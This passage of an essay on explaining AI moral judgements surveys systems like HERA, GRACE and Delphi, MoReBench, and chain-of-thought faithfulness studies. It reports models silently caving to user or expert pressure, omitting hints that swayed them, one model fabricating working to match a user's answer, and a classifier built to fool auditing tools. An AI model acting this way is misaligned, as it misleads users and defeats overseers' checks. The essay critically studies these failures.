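- A necessary part of a sufficient reason is a condition that meets both tests. Only one does: refraining does not cause the death of person 1.

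HERA turns the last of these into a sentence stating that refraining is permissible because it does not cause the death of person 1. Lindner and Möllney adapted the idea from the philosopher J. L. Mackie's account of causes, and they find that such reasons tend to be short and to the point. Sufficient reasons better show the general rule behind a verdict, while necessary reasons better show what would have changed it.

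These reasons are faithful by construction, because HERA extracts them from the same formula that decides the verdict, but they can still be unsatisfying. Suppose that pulling the lever would kill both people. Either death is enough to forbid it, so neither is necessary, and HERA finds no condition that is both sufficient and necessary. It then has to give a longer explanation, though a person would just say that pulling the lever kills two people. Lindner and Möllney also borrow a case from the philosopher Michael Stocker, in which someone visits a friend in hospital. It would be strange to tell the friend "I visit you because visiting is not bad", when he would hope to hear that the visitor cares about him.

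A more serious problem is that people do much of the moral thinking before HERA runs. Its deontological principle permits any action that is not bad in itself, so it permits pulling the lever, although many textbooks say deontology forbids it. Lindner and Möllney point out that a modeller could get the textbook verdict by assigning pulling the lever a negative value. HERA would then report that pulling is impermissible because it is bad. That report would be faithful, but the only explanation for why pulling is bad would be that the modeller had given it a negative value. The family of patient A were in a similar position when they learned the weights in the hospital's formula.

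### Ranking reasons that conflict

Under do-no-harm, one bad consequence is enough to forbid an action, whatever good the action would do. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) proposes a design that can handle conflicting reasons. It uses a logic by the philosopher John Horty, in which a reason is a rule that applies unless a stronger one overrides it.

In their example, a simulated robot has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water, where they will drown unless the robot pulls them out. If the robot walks into someone on the bridge, it knocks that person in. The robot has two rules:

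1. If a person is on the bridge, wait.
2. If a person is drowning, rescue them.

The second rule ranks above the first. Usually the robot can obey both, but sometimes the only way to reach the drowning person is across the occupied bridge. When no next move fits both rules, the program sets aside the lower-ranked one and blocks every move that could not begin a rescue. The robot then chooses among the remaining moves as usual, using what it has learned about completing its task. The explanation for why it didn't wait is that someone was drowning, and that this reason outranks the other.

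The robot learns these rules from a "moral judge", a person or another program that watches what it does and objects when it goes wrong. Suppose the robot has both rules but no ranking, so it picks one at random and ends up waiting. The judge says the robot should have rescued the person in the water, because she was drowning. The robot then ranks the rescue rule above whatever rules it was following at the time. If it had lacked the rescue rule, it would have added it. Baum and colleagues argue that this kind of criticism comes naturally to people, which seems right, and that this is an advantage over asking them to put a number on how bad a drowning is.

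But a single correction ranks one rule strictly above another, and the robot applies that ranking in later conflicts between them, however the cases differ. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, built the first working version of such an agent. She considers one that has learned to put rescue first and therefore pushes a person off the bridge to reach someone who is drowning. She thinks its reasoning is arguably sound and its action therefore morally justifiable. Many people would disagree, since the person it pushes in will also drown unless the robot comes back in time, but they could see exactly which ranking they disagreed with.

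Dargasz reports that her agent learned its reasons from feedback and then acted on them in small simulated worlds, where the judge was a rule-based program. Human judges would contradict one another and sometimes themselves, and Baum and colleagues leave the problem of inconsistent feedback to later research.

*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* applies the same approach to a language model that acts as a therapist. A separate moral module holds the ranked rules and determines which kinds of action the chatbot may take. Its initial rules are to protect sensitive data and follow the patient's wishes. When a patient writes that she is going to the park and will hurt herself, the module classes her location as sensitive, so the chatbot keeps it private and does nothing. A human overseer objects that the chatbot should have reported the danger, and the module adds a rule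 requiring this and ranks it above privacy.

Later the patient sends the same message but asks the chatbot not to intervene. Reporting the danger now conflicts with following her wishes, and the module doesn't rank one above the other. It permits both and leaves the choice to the chatbot, which can estimate how likely she is to hurt herself and whether an intervention would work. This is more sensible than choosing at random, as the bridge robot does. But the explicit reasons show only why each option was permissible, not why the system chose to call for help or stay silent, which is what the patient's family would most want to know.

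### Delphi's bare verdicts

Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI took a different approach with Delphi, a language model they trained on 1.7 million crowdsourced moral judgements. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) introduced the system, and Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) described it again in a journal article, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*. A user could type in almost anything and get a verdict of a few words. The magazine Nautilus reported that Delphi's response to "being adopted" was "It's okay", and that it rated becoming a robot "bad" but becoming a cyborg "acceptable". Delphi gave no reasons for these verdicts, so users could not find out why it rated becoming a robot "bad".

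*A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021) sets out the main objections, one of which is that the training data mixed moral judgements with other kinds. Delphi's output for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "It's bad", and for drinking coffee as a Mormon it was "you shouldn't". The first is medical advice, and the second presumably reflects a religious rule. Talat and colleagues present this as a fault in the data, but the examples also show what a reason would add. If the soy milk verdict had included "because it will make you ill", readers could tell that it wasn't a moral judgement.

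They also object to turning a description of what people think into a prescription. On their reconstruction, training adjusts the model to maximise

∑ log *p*(*j* | *s*),

where *s* is the description of a situation and *j* is the judgement that a human annotator gave. A model that does this well predicts what those annotators would say. Much of the text came from Reddit, including a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel, and the annotators whose backgrounds were on record were mostly white and in the United States. Delphi's developers said that it was a model of descriptive ethics and acknowledged its focus on English-speaking American culture. Talat and colleagues reply that any system that issues moral judgements is prescribing, whatever its developers call it. The reply seems fair, given how Delphi worded its output. "Most of our annotators would call this rude"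 describes an opinion, while "It's rude" is a verdict.

They also argue that an average of opinions can't replace ethics, which people work out by arguing and by dissenting from majority views. People who disagree with Delphi can't argue with it, because it has given no argument. Finally, nobody can hold Delphi to account for a bad verdict, an objection that Sparrow and Flenady later developed into the testimony gap.

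According to *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, Delphi predicted moral judgements very accurately but had systematic biases, and later work that combined it with explicit symbolic reasoning made it more consistent.

### Arguments from language models

Current language models will give Tom a verdict about Dana's novel with several paragraphs of argument. They learned to argue by training on vast amounts of text, and developers then shaped what they say with further training.

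Some of that training uses written principles. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, a model drafts an answer, criticises it in light of a principle, and rewrites it. The developers then train the model on the rewritten answers. OpenAI's deliberative alignment trains a model to recall the relevant parts of a written policy and reason about them in its chain of thought before it answers. If the developer publishes the principles, users can compare an answer with them and complain when the two don't match.

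However, these principles only affect how developers train a network, which then produces the verdict, whereas do-no-harm directly determines HERA's verdict. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* objects that Constitutional AI still relies on black-box neural reasoning and has no transparent way to justify its outputs. Nothing in such a model's design would prevent it from citing a principle of honesty and then recommending a lie.

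When a language model gives its reasons before its verdict, the reasons can influence the verdict, because the model produces text piece by piece and each piece depends on what comes before it. But the model might have given the same verdict after a different argument, or after none. Researchers have to test for this, and the next section covers their experiments.

### Coverage or a guarantee

Logic-based systems therefore guarantee that their reasons are faithful but cover few cases, while language models cover nearly any case without that guarantee. *Minimum Levels of Interpretability for Artificial Moral Agents* (Vijayaraghavan and Badea, 2023) describes a similar trade-off between systems that start from principles and systems that learn from data. Systems that start from principles are more rigid, but people can check their verdicts against what the principles imply.

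To get advice about Dana from HERA, somebody would have to list Tom's options, work out what each would cause, and put a number on Dana's disappointment. If Tom then thought of a kinder way to tell her the truth, they would have to revise the model. Computing time is also a limit, since in 2019 explaining a verdict under the more complex principle of double effect took several minutes on a desktop computer. Baum and colleagues' robot can learn new rules, but its designers had to tell it which facts are morally relevant and which moves count as a rescue.

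The guarantee is also limited to the step from the encoded facts and rules to the verdict. It doesn't ensure that the rules are good or that the facts are right.

This matters for hybrid designs, which Vijayaraghavan and Badea favour and which GRACE exemplifies. The natural way to get both coverage and a guarantee is to use a neural network to interpret the situation and logic to choose the action. Suppose the therapist's patient writes only that she is going to the park and wants to thank the therapist for everything. A human therapist might be alarmed. If the network doesn't flag a risk of harm, the moral module will apply the privacy rule and explain that it kept quiet because her location is sensitive. That explanation would accurately describe the module's reasoning but omit the risk of harm, which was the only fact that mattered.

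### Grading reasons instead of verdicts

Without a guarantee, people who rely on a language model's reasons need some way to judge them. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluated the moral competence of language models. All but one tested the models' verdicts, and 52 compared the verdicts with a reference answer, often the judgements of crowd workers. Only 27 assessed the quality of the models' reasoning.

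They think that grading against a correct answer is a mistake except in extreme cases. Reasonable people disagree on most moral questions of any complexity, so a researcher who wants a single right answer has to combine their judgements somehow. Different methods give different results, and the combined judgements can contradict one another even if each person's judgements are consistent. They cite a result by Christian List and Philip Pettit, which an example can illustrate. Three annotators consider Tom's misleading answer to his brother about the used car. They all agree that the answer is wrong if and only if it would mislead his brother and Tom owes his brother the truth about the gearbox.

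| | Would it mislead him? | Does Tom owe him the truth? | Is it wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second annotator | Yes | No | No |
| Third annotator | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each annotator is consistent, but by majority vote the annotators accept both grounds for calling the answer wrong and still conclude that it isn't wrong. A model that matched the majority on every question would get full marks for inconsistent answers.

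Snoswell and colleagues instead propose that models should be reasonable, the standard people in a pluralistic society hold one another to. A reasonable agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, can support them with adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike, and makes only understandable mistakes. They suggest dividing moral justification into steps and comparing models with human experts at each step.

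They also complain that almost every test gives the model a short description in which the morally relevant facts already stand out, which they say does "99% of the work on behalf of the model". Tom had to notice for himself that his brother was relying on him, and a test that mentions this in the question can't show whether a model would have noticed. Of the 69 papers, only one gave models something like a raw stream of information to search, and only three tested whether models could tell when they needed to know more.

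People who disagree about a verdict often also disagree about which reasons are good, so grading reasons may not avoid the problem of disagreement. But they may well agree on which considerations an answer has to address. For example, someone who thinks Tom should spare Dana's feelings can still accept that an answer is worse if it ignores her plan to quit her job.

### MoReBench

*MoReBench* (2025) relies on this kind of agreement. It contains 1,000 moral dilemmas, and 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about them. In some dilemmas a person wants advice, such as whether to force down an unappealing meal that a friend cooked as a caring gesture. In others an AI has to act, such as a research agent that could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

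For each dilemma, an expert wrote at least 20 criteria, and a second expert reviewed them. Each criterion concerns one point and has a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically harmful). Five groups of criteria cover whether the reasoning identifies the relevant considerations, proceeds clearly, weighs those considerations logically, helps the person decide, and avoids harmful advice. A response scores 100 if it meets every positive criterion and no negative one, and 0 if it does the reverse.

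A language model does the grading. To choose it, the developers compared several candidates with human experts on 7,176 judgements about whether a response met a criterion. They picked GPT-oss-120b, which scored 76 out of 100 on F1, a measure of accuracy. GPT-5 scored 77 but cost about 80 times as much. With a score of 76, the chosen grader still makes a fair number of mistakes, which matter less for an average over hundreds of dilemmas than for the score on a single dilemma.

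To check that the criteria don't favor one side, two groups of experts tried to write high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions in the same 30 dilemmas. Their average scores were 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, and the difference was not statistically significant. This supports the idea that people can grade moral reasoning without agreeing on the verdict, though 30 dilemmas is a small sample. The experts' scores also show that the criteria are demanding, so a model that scores 0.5 isn't necessarily reasoning badly.

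The main results come from 14 models available in 2025, which their developers have since replaced with stronger ones. The figures below are for the reasoning the models wrote before their final answers.

| Group of criteria | Average share satisfied | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids harmful advice | 81.1% | 72.0–85.5% |
| Clear process | 53.6% | 32.1–71.0% |
| Identifies considerations | 52.7% | 32.1–69.1% |
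| Helpful outcome | 50.1% | 27.0–71.1% |
| Logical process | 47.9% | 26.9–65.1% |

The models were much better at avoiding harmful advice than at weighing considerations against each other. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, missed that students who rely too heavily on an AI chess tutor might do worse in their next tournament. Claude Opus 4.1 tended to discuss the considerations in a detached way and recommend a compromise without saying what to do. Scores barely correlated with results on tests of mathematics, coding or general reasoning.

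Some of the differences between models probably come from the way *MoReBench* measures reasoning. The largest model in a family never had the highest overall score, perhaps because larger models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which leaves the grader less to credit. A second version of the score corrects for length by dividing the original score by the average number of characters, in thousands. With this correction, the largest model came first in four of the five families that *MoReBench* compared by size. Comparisons between companies are also doubtful, because the developers of closed models usually release only summaries of the reasoning, and a summary will leave out things that would have earned points.

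*MoReBench* also includes 150 dilemmas in which a model must reason within a given moral theory. The models did best with Kantian ethics (65.9%) and utilitarianism (64.8%), and less well with Aristotle's virtue ethics (58.0%) and David Gauthier's contractarianism (56.7%), which derives morality from what self-interested people would agree to. A user who asks a model for a virtue ethicist's view may therefore get weaker reasoning than one who asks for a utilitarian's.

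This meets much of what Snoswell and colleagues ask for, but the dilemmas are still ready-made descriptions, averaging 195 words. The criteria also apply to only one dilemma at a time. Snoswell and colleagues hold that a justification is valuable only if the agent would treat the same considerations as binding in similar cases, and a high score on one dilemma doesn't show that it would.

Snoswell and colleagues hope that good grading will help train models as well as measure them. It is usually easier to recognise a good argument than to write one, so developers could train a grader on examples of good moral reasoning and then reward models for reasoning that it rates highly. This might well produce better arguments, but a model that learns to score well with a grader may also learn to write reasons that look good and have little to do with its verdicts. Snoswell and colleagues insist that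 a model's justifications should be both good arguments and true accounts of its verdicts, but none of the 69 papers they surveyed had tested whether the accounts were true.

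## Are the stated reasons the ones that produced the verdict?

Researchers usually test an explanation by changing a detail in the input that should not matter, then checking whether the verdict changes and whether the explanation mentions that detail. Suppose Tom asks his advisor about Dana's novel again and adds, "I think a small lie is fine here." If the advisor now tells him to lie, and explains only that friends should be kind, its explanation leaves out Tom's remark, which changed the verdict.

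Tom could also remove a reason that the explanation does cite. If he deletes Dana's plan to quit her job and the verdict stays the same, her plan may not have contributed to the verdict. But this result is harder to interpret, because a verdict can have two reasons that would each have been enough alone. When pulling the lever would kill two people, HERA still forbids pulling it if the modeller removes one of the deaths, even though both counted against it.

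Someone also has to decide what should not affect the verdict. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) puts morally irrelevant text before dilemmas, which is a fairly uncontroversial choice. Whether an expert's opinion should count is more debatable, since defenders of moral deference might want the advisor to consider it. But testing faithfulness doesn't require settling this. If the expert's opinion decided the verdict, a faithful explanation has to include it, whether or not the advisor was right to follow it.

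### Explanation tools

Two of the best-known explanation tools, LIME and SHAP, are older than today's chatbots. Both give each input a number for how much it contributed to a verdict. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), works in three steps:

1. Make many slightly altered copies of the case.
2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Fit a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily.

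The weights in that sum are the explanation. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which instead compares the model's output for the case with its output for one or more reference cases and uses Shapley values to divide the difference among the inputs.

The two can disagree about the same verdict. Take the version of the hospital's score that multiplies the survival chance by life-years ÷ 40. If *u* and *v* are small changes to patient B's two inputs, B's score becomes

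(0.6 + *u*) × (0.75 + *v*) = 0.45 + 0.75*u* + 0.6*v* + *uv*,

and *uv* is tiny. LIME would therefore give survival a weight of about 0.75 and life-years a weight of about 0.6. With patient A as the reference, SHAP gives life-years +0.35 and survival −0.10, as calculated earlier. A doctor who read the first explanation would think that survival mattered most. A doctor who read the second would think that B won on life-years despite a poor chance of survival.

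Neither tool is wrong, because LIME estimates how B's score would respond to small changes, while SHAP explains B's lead over A. SHAP's result also depends on which patient B is compared with. If the doctor compared B with patient C, who has the same life-years as B and a survival chance of 0.5, SHAP would attribute B's whole lead of 0.075 to survival. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues found that popular tools often disagree in practice, and that data scientists tend to resolve the disagreements with rules of thumb.

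A dishonest developer can also exploit the altered copies. Many describe people who could not exist, so a program can learn to recognise the copies. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built a classifier that judged real defendants by race but switched to a harmless feature whenever it received an artificial copy. The tools then reported the harmless feature. Few developers would go to this trouble, but an auditor who relied on LIME alone could not tell which developers had done so.

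In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Rudin argues for using interpretable models from the start, citing a dispute over COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts have used to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's scores, found that the simple model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS was biased. Rudin objects that a simple model fitted this way can depend on race even when the original does not, for example if the original handles age in a way that the simple model can't copy. Because COMPAS's workings are secret, outsiders could not determine whether it depended on race.

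Rudin contrasts COMPAS with a list of rules that predicted rearrest about as well on data from Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Rudin denies that people have to give up accuracy for a readable model when the data are tables of meaningful facts like these.

This argument is strong for decisions about bail, credit and hospital beds. A defendant could see why the list flagged him and object that being a young man is no reason to hold anybody. But nobody has a short list of rules that could answer Tom's question about Dana, so the argument hardly applies to advisors that have to handle ordinary language.

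### Planting a hint

A language model's explanation can leave out what influenced its answer, though for a while many people took a chain of thought as a record of how the model had reached its answer. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 reasoning questions and biased them either by making option A the correct answer in every worked example or by having the user suggest an answer. Both methods made the models choose the favoured option more often, and a wrong suggestion from the user cut GPT-3.5's accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported the biased answers, and only one mentioned what had biased the model.

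They also tested social stereotypes. One question described an encounter between a Black man and a white man, with weak evidence about each, and asked who had been trying to buy drugs. A second version swapped the evidence between the two men. In one example the model blamed the Black man both times, each time citing the evidence that pointed to him, so either explanation would have looked reasonable on its own.

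Reasoning models, which developers train to write out long reasoning before they answer, do better but still omit a great deal. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so the omissions were not due to lack of space.

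In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions without hints, then again with hints pointing to a wrong option, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured it. Young counted a hint as influential only if the model switched to the hinted option, which happened in 10,276 cases where the hint was a piece of text. Another language model then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and also varied with the type of hint.

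| Hint | Influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% |
| An expert favours this answer | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question contain the answer | 69.9% |
| The grading program expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone stole the answer key | 79.4% |

The stated reasoning was least faithful about social pressure. This is a bad sign for moral advice, because people who ask for it often reveal what they hope to hear.

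The percentages depend heavily on the method. Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice the earlier figure, probably in part because his hints were more explicit and his judge more lenient. A second way of grading the same 10,276 cases raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. The conclusion that models often leave out what swayed them is therefore safer than any single figure for a model's faithfulness.

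Young also compared the reasoning with the final answer, using a rougher keyword search. The reasoning mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of cases, while the answer did so in about 28.6%. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. He suggests that models recognise the influence and suppress it. But the prompts asked for exactly one option, so the answers may have left out the hint simply because they were short. Either way, a user who sees only the answer will usually not find out about the hint.

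### Does leaving something out make an explanation unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, think the hint test wrongly counts incomplete chains of thought as unfaithful. A network's computation is spread over a huge number of parts, so any readable account of it has to leave things out. They replaced each chain of thought that had failed the hint test with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one. Those chains of thought had helped produce the answer even though they never mentioned the hint.

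Zaman and Srivastava also gave models more chances to mention the hint. If a model mentions it with probability *p* in each independent attempt, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts mentions it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With 16 attempts, this probability reached almost 90% for one small model given the professor's hint, but stayed below 50% for the other two. Extra attempts hardly helped with hints hidden in tags or visual markers. Zaman and Srivastava interpret the improvement as a sign that the models had merely been selective about what they mentioned.

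They are right that a missing hint doesn't make the rest of an explanation false. But by the same formula, a model that mentions the hint only 13% of the time would have an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, and Tom reads only one explanation. What the explanation leaves out also matters. If software ranked April low because of her race, and its explanation covered only her hobbies and university, it would not help Herbert to learn that the explanation was incomplete rather than unfaithful.

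*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tests models without hints, by checking whether they give the same answer to two opposite questions and support it with a different argument each time. For example, a model might answer "yes" both when asked whether the first of two rivers is longer and when asked whether the second is. Models that reason at length before answering did better on these tests but were still not entirely faithful.

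### Comparing the explanation with the computation

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the sum's rough size, another determined its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

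The model had presumably learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, and to do addition separately, by training on sums. Nothing in its training required its explanation to match its method. The same could be true of moral verdicts, since models are also trained on a great many moral arguments.

In another example, a user asked for help with a calculation the model could not really do, and said he had got 4. The last step was to multiply by 5 and round down. The researchers found that the model had worked backwards from the user's answer to an intermediate value of 0.8, which it then presented as the result of a calculation. This is stronger evidence than a hint test can give, because it shows how the user's answer got into the working. However, the researchers traced these steps in a more readable stand-in for the network rather than the network itself.

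### Moral verdicts

*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) compares the reasons models give when prompted to reason before a moral verdict with those they give when prompted for the verdict first. The study used 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car has lost its brakes and can save only one of two groups. A second model sorted the reasons into 16 types. Half were consequentialist, such as saving the most lives, and half were deontological, such as treating everyone equally or protecting the vulnerable.

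They subtracted the share of deontological reasons from the share of consequentialist ones, so a score of +1 means all the reasons were consequentialist and −1 means all were deontological. They also scored how far the models favoured the larger group.

| | Reasons first | Verdict first |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist minus deontological share | +0.05 | +0.23 |
| Preference for the larger group (0 to 1) | 0.79 | 0.64 |

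Samway and colleagues describe the reasoning before the verdict as mainly deontological, but averaged over all the models it was almost evenly split and leaned slightly consequentialist. The shift towards consequentialist reasons after the verdict is clearer. It is also rather odd, because the models gave more of these reasons in the condition where they saved fewer people. This may be partly because the reasons counted as consequentialist include saving whoever has contributed most to society, which can favour one doctor over five criminals.

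They suggest that reasons given before the verdict are more faithful than reasons given after it. Across models, the earlier reasons were better predictors of how far a model favoured the larger group. But they acknowledge that they can't establish causation, which is hard with this design because the two sets of reasons come from different prompts that also led to different verdicts. The models may have given different reasons because their verdicts differed. A better test would let a model reason its way to a verdict, then hide that reasoning from the model and ask it to explain the same verdict.

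Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, applied something closer to the hint test to moral questions. They told nine older models that experts or most people favoured one of two answers, without saying why. Under strong pressure towards the answer the benchmark counted as wrong, the models abandoned 37.1% of the moral answers they had got right. This rose to 50.7% when the models reasoned first. GPT-4o's rate rose from 13.1% to 34.1%.

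The paper's main claim is that, on moral questions, models follow helpful and misleading pressure equally often. This is less informative than it seems, because before any pressure the models agreed with the benchmark on 50.3% of the moral questions, about the rate expected from a coin flip. If their answers bear no relation to the benchmark's, "helpful" and "misleading" pressure hardly differ for the models, and similar responses to both are to be expected. The paper still shows that an unsupported appeal to authority can change a moral verdict, and that writing out the reasoning does not reliably prevent this.

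Kim and Flanigan also classified 250 chains of thought in which a model had given in to pressure on a moral question. In 16%, the reasoning reached the benchmark's answer and the model then gave the other one, so the stated reasons did not produce the verdict. In 81.6%, the pressure had affected the reasoning. Such reasoning can still be faithful, because a model that openly defers to the experts in its chain of thought is reporting its reason accurately, even if the reason is poor.

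The way someone tells a story can also change the verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, varied the framing of everyday conflicts while keeping the facts the same, and found that explicit deliberation made verdicts only slightly more stable.

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) looked for mismatches between the reasons models give and the choices they make. The researchers used Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles, to classify over 600 responses to six classic dilemmas. For most of the 13 models, reasons and choices broadly matched, but some models gave high-stage reasons for what the researchers considered low-stage choices. This is weak evidence that the stated reasons didn't produce the choices, because Kohlberg's stages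 classify reasons, not acts. In his best-known dilemma, a man must decide whether to steal a drug for his dying wife, and either choice can be defended with reasons from any stage.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that is more useful for someone in April's position. The researchers search hiring, loan and university admission verdicts for features that sway a model without appearing in its reasoning. Suppose a company tests 1,000 pairs of applications, identical except for one feature. Both versions get the same verdict in 950 pairs, only the version with the feature succeeds in 40, and only the version without it succeeds in 10. If the feature made no difference, the 50 changed verdicts should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 40 to 10 would occur about once in 40,000 tries. The researchers then discard any feature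 that the model mentions in its reasoning. In the hiring task, several biases remained after this step.

### Training models to describe themselves

If models learn to explain and to decide separately, developers could try training them to make the two match. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tried this partly on moral questions. In one, a woman ate the last donut, which her husband was saving for the morning, and teased him about it. When asked whether this was morally unacceptable, GPT-OSS-120B answered yes. When the user added that she thought the answer was no, the model answered no. In its chain of thought, it mentioned her opinion in passing, but the reason it gave was that eating the donut was a minor matter.

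The training works as follows:

1. Run the model on a question with and without a cue, such as the user's opinion.
2. Show a second model the reasoning from the run with the cue, and ask it to predict the answer without the cue.
3. If the prediction is wrong, have the first model rewrite its reasoning to acknowledge the cue's influence.
4. Train the first model on the reasoning that allows correct predictions, and against the reasoning that doesn't.

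After training, the model wrote in its reasoning that people would typically judge the act unacceptable and that it would adjust its response to fit the user's perspective, and it again answered no. It was just as sycophantic as before, but the user could now see this and discount the verdict. She had no reason to do so when the model presented the verdict as its own assessment of the donut.

The training raised the second model's score at spotting influence by 31 to 48 points out of 100 across four sets of questions, two of them moral. The score penalises false alarms, so the trained model could not score well by blaming the user's opinion every time. But Hase and Potts found little improvement when the cue was evidence against an answer, and training on cues did not help with more general changes to a question.

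Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to answer direct questions about themselves. One task was to predict whether removing a hint would change the model's answer, and what the new answer would be. Qwen3-8B was completely right about itself 8.9% of the time before this training and 83.4% of the time after it. A different model with the same training was right about Qwen3-8B only 58.1% of the time. This suggests that a model can use some information about its own workings that isn't available to others.

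The hints in that task were as simple as "Hint: A", whereas a moral dilemma involves many considerations. Both methods also rely on experiments to find the true explanation before training the model to give it. They can extend the experiments' results to similar cases but can't replace the experiments, and Li and colleagues warn that people should still check self-descriptions by more rigorous methods when the stakes are high. A model's reasoning also doesn't necessarily become more revealing as models get larger. Hase and Potts tested three related models before training them, and the score for spotting influence was 35 out of 100 for both the smallest model and the largest, which is almost 60 times the size of the smallest.

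### People do this too

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't observe the causes of their own judgements. In one of their studies, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, almost everyone denied that it had affected their choice. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain such choices using common assumptions about what makes a product good. Claude 3.5 Haiku did something similar when it explained its sum by the usual method for adding.

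Jonathan Haidt extended the idea to morality in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), arguing that moral judgements usually come from quick intuitions and that people find reasons afterwards. His best-known evidence comes from interviews about a story in which a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, sleep together once, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and come to no harm. Many people said this was wrong and cited risks that the story had ruled out. When the interviewer pointed this out, they often kept the verdict and admitted they couldn't explain it, which Haidt called moral dumbfounding.

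Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark*, found that many participants didn't believe the affair would do no harm. Once the researchers took this into account, very few people counted as dumbfounded. Participants who cited harm may therefore have been giving their real reason. McHugh and colleagues have replied that people who endorse a principle about harm often fail to state it unprompted or to apply it consistently elsewhere. Even if Haidt is right, his participants differ from the language models in that they admitted they had run out of reasons, whereas a language model can nearly always produce another one.

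*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) provides stronger evidence that people give false accounts of their moral views. The researchers asked 160 people in Sweden how far they agreed with a series of moral statements. They had rigged the clipboard so that, as participants turned the pages, a slip carrying some of the statements came away and exposed reversed versions underneath. Someone who had agreed that an action can be permissible even if it might harm the innocent now appeared to have agreed that it can't be.

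The researchers then asked participants to read out and explain some of their answers, including two of the reversed ones. About 69% accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued clearly for the opposite of a view they had just expressed. The reasons participants gave for the reversed answers could not have produced their original answers, because those reasons supported the opposite view. Some who accepted a reversal may have been unsure to begin with, or too polite to object.

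### Is it a double standard?

Findings like these strengthen the double-standard objection, which Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) develop in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. A judge explains a ruling by describing her beliefs, aims and reasons, and nobody expects her to explain what happened in her brain. Zerilli and colleagues think that explanations at the same level should normally be enough for an algorithm.

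Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) reply, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, that explanations of machines should sometimes meet a higher standard than explanations of people. Explanations in terms of beliefs and aims work well for people, but someone investigating why an automated car crashed may also need to know how it was designed.

They get some support, though less than one might think, from the idea that people understand one another's mistakes but can't anticipate a machine's. A model that favours option A because of its place on the list is fairly similar to a shopper who favours the stockings on the right.

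More important, one model can decide a great many cases. If Herbert has a hidden prejudice, it affects the people who apply to his company, while the same prejudice in popular software would affect applicants wherever they applied. Institutions also don't simply trust people's accounts of themselves when a lot is at stake. Courts let a losing party appeal, and a tribunal that suspects an employer of discrimination can look at whom he has hired as well as what he says. So the evidence about human confabulation could equally support stricter checks on people.

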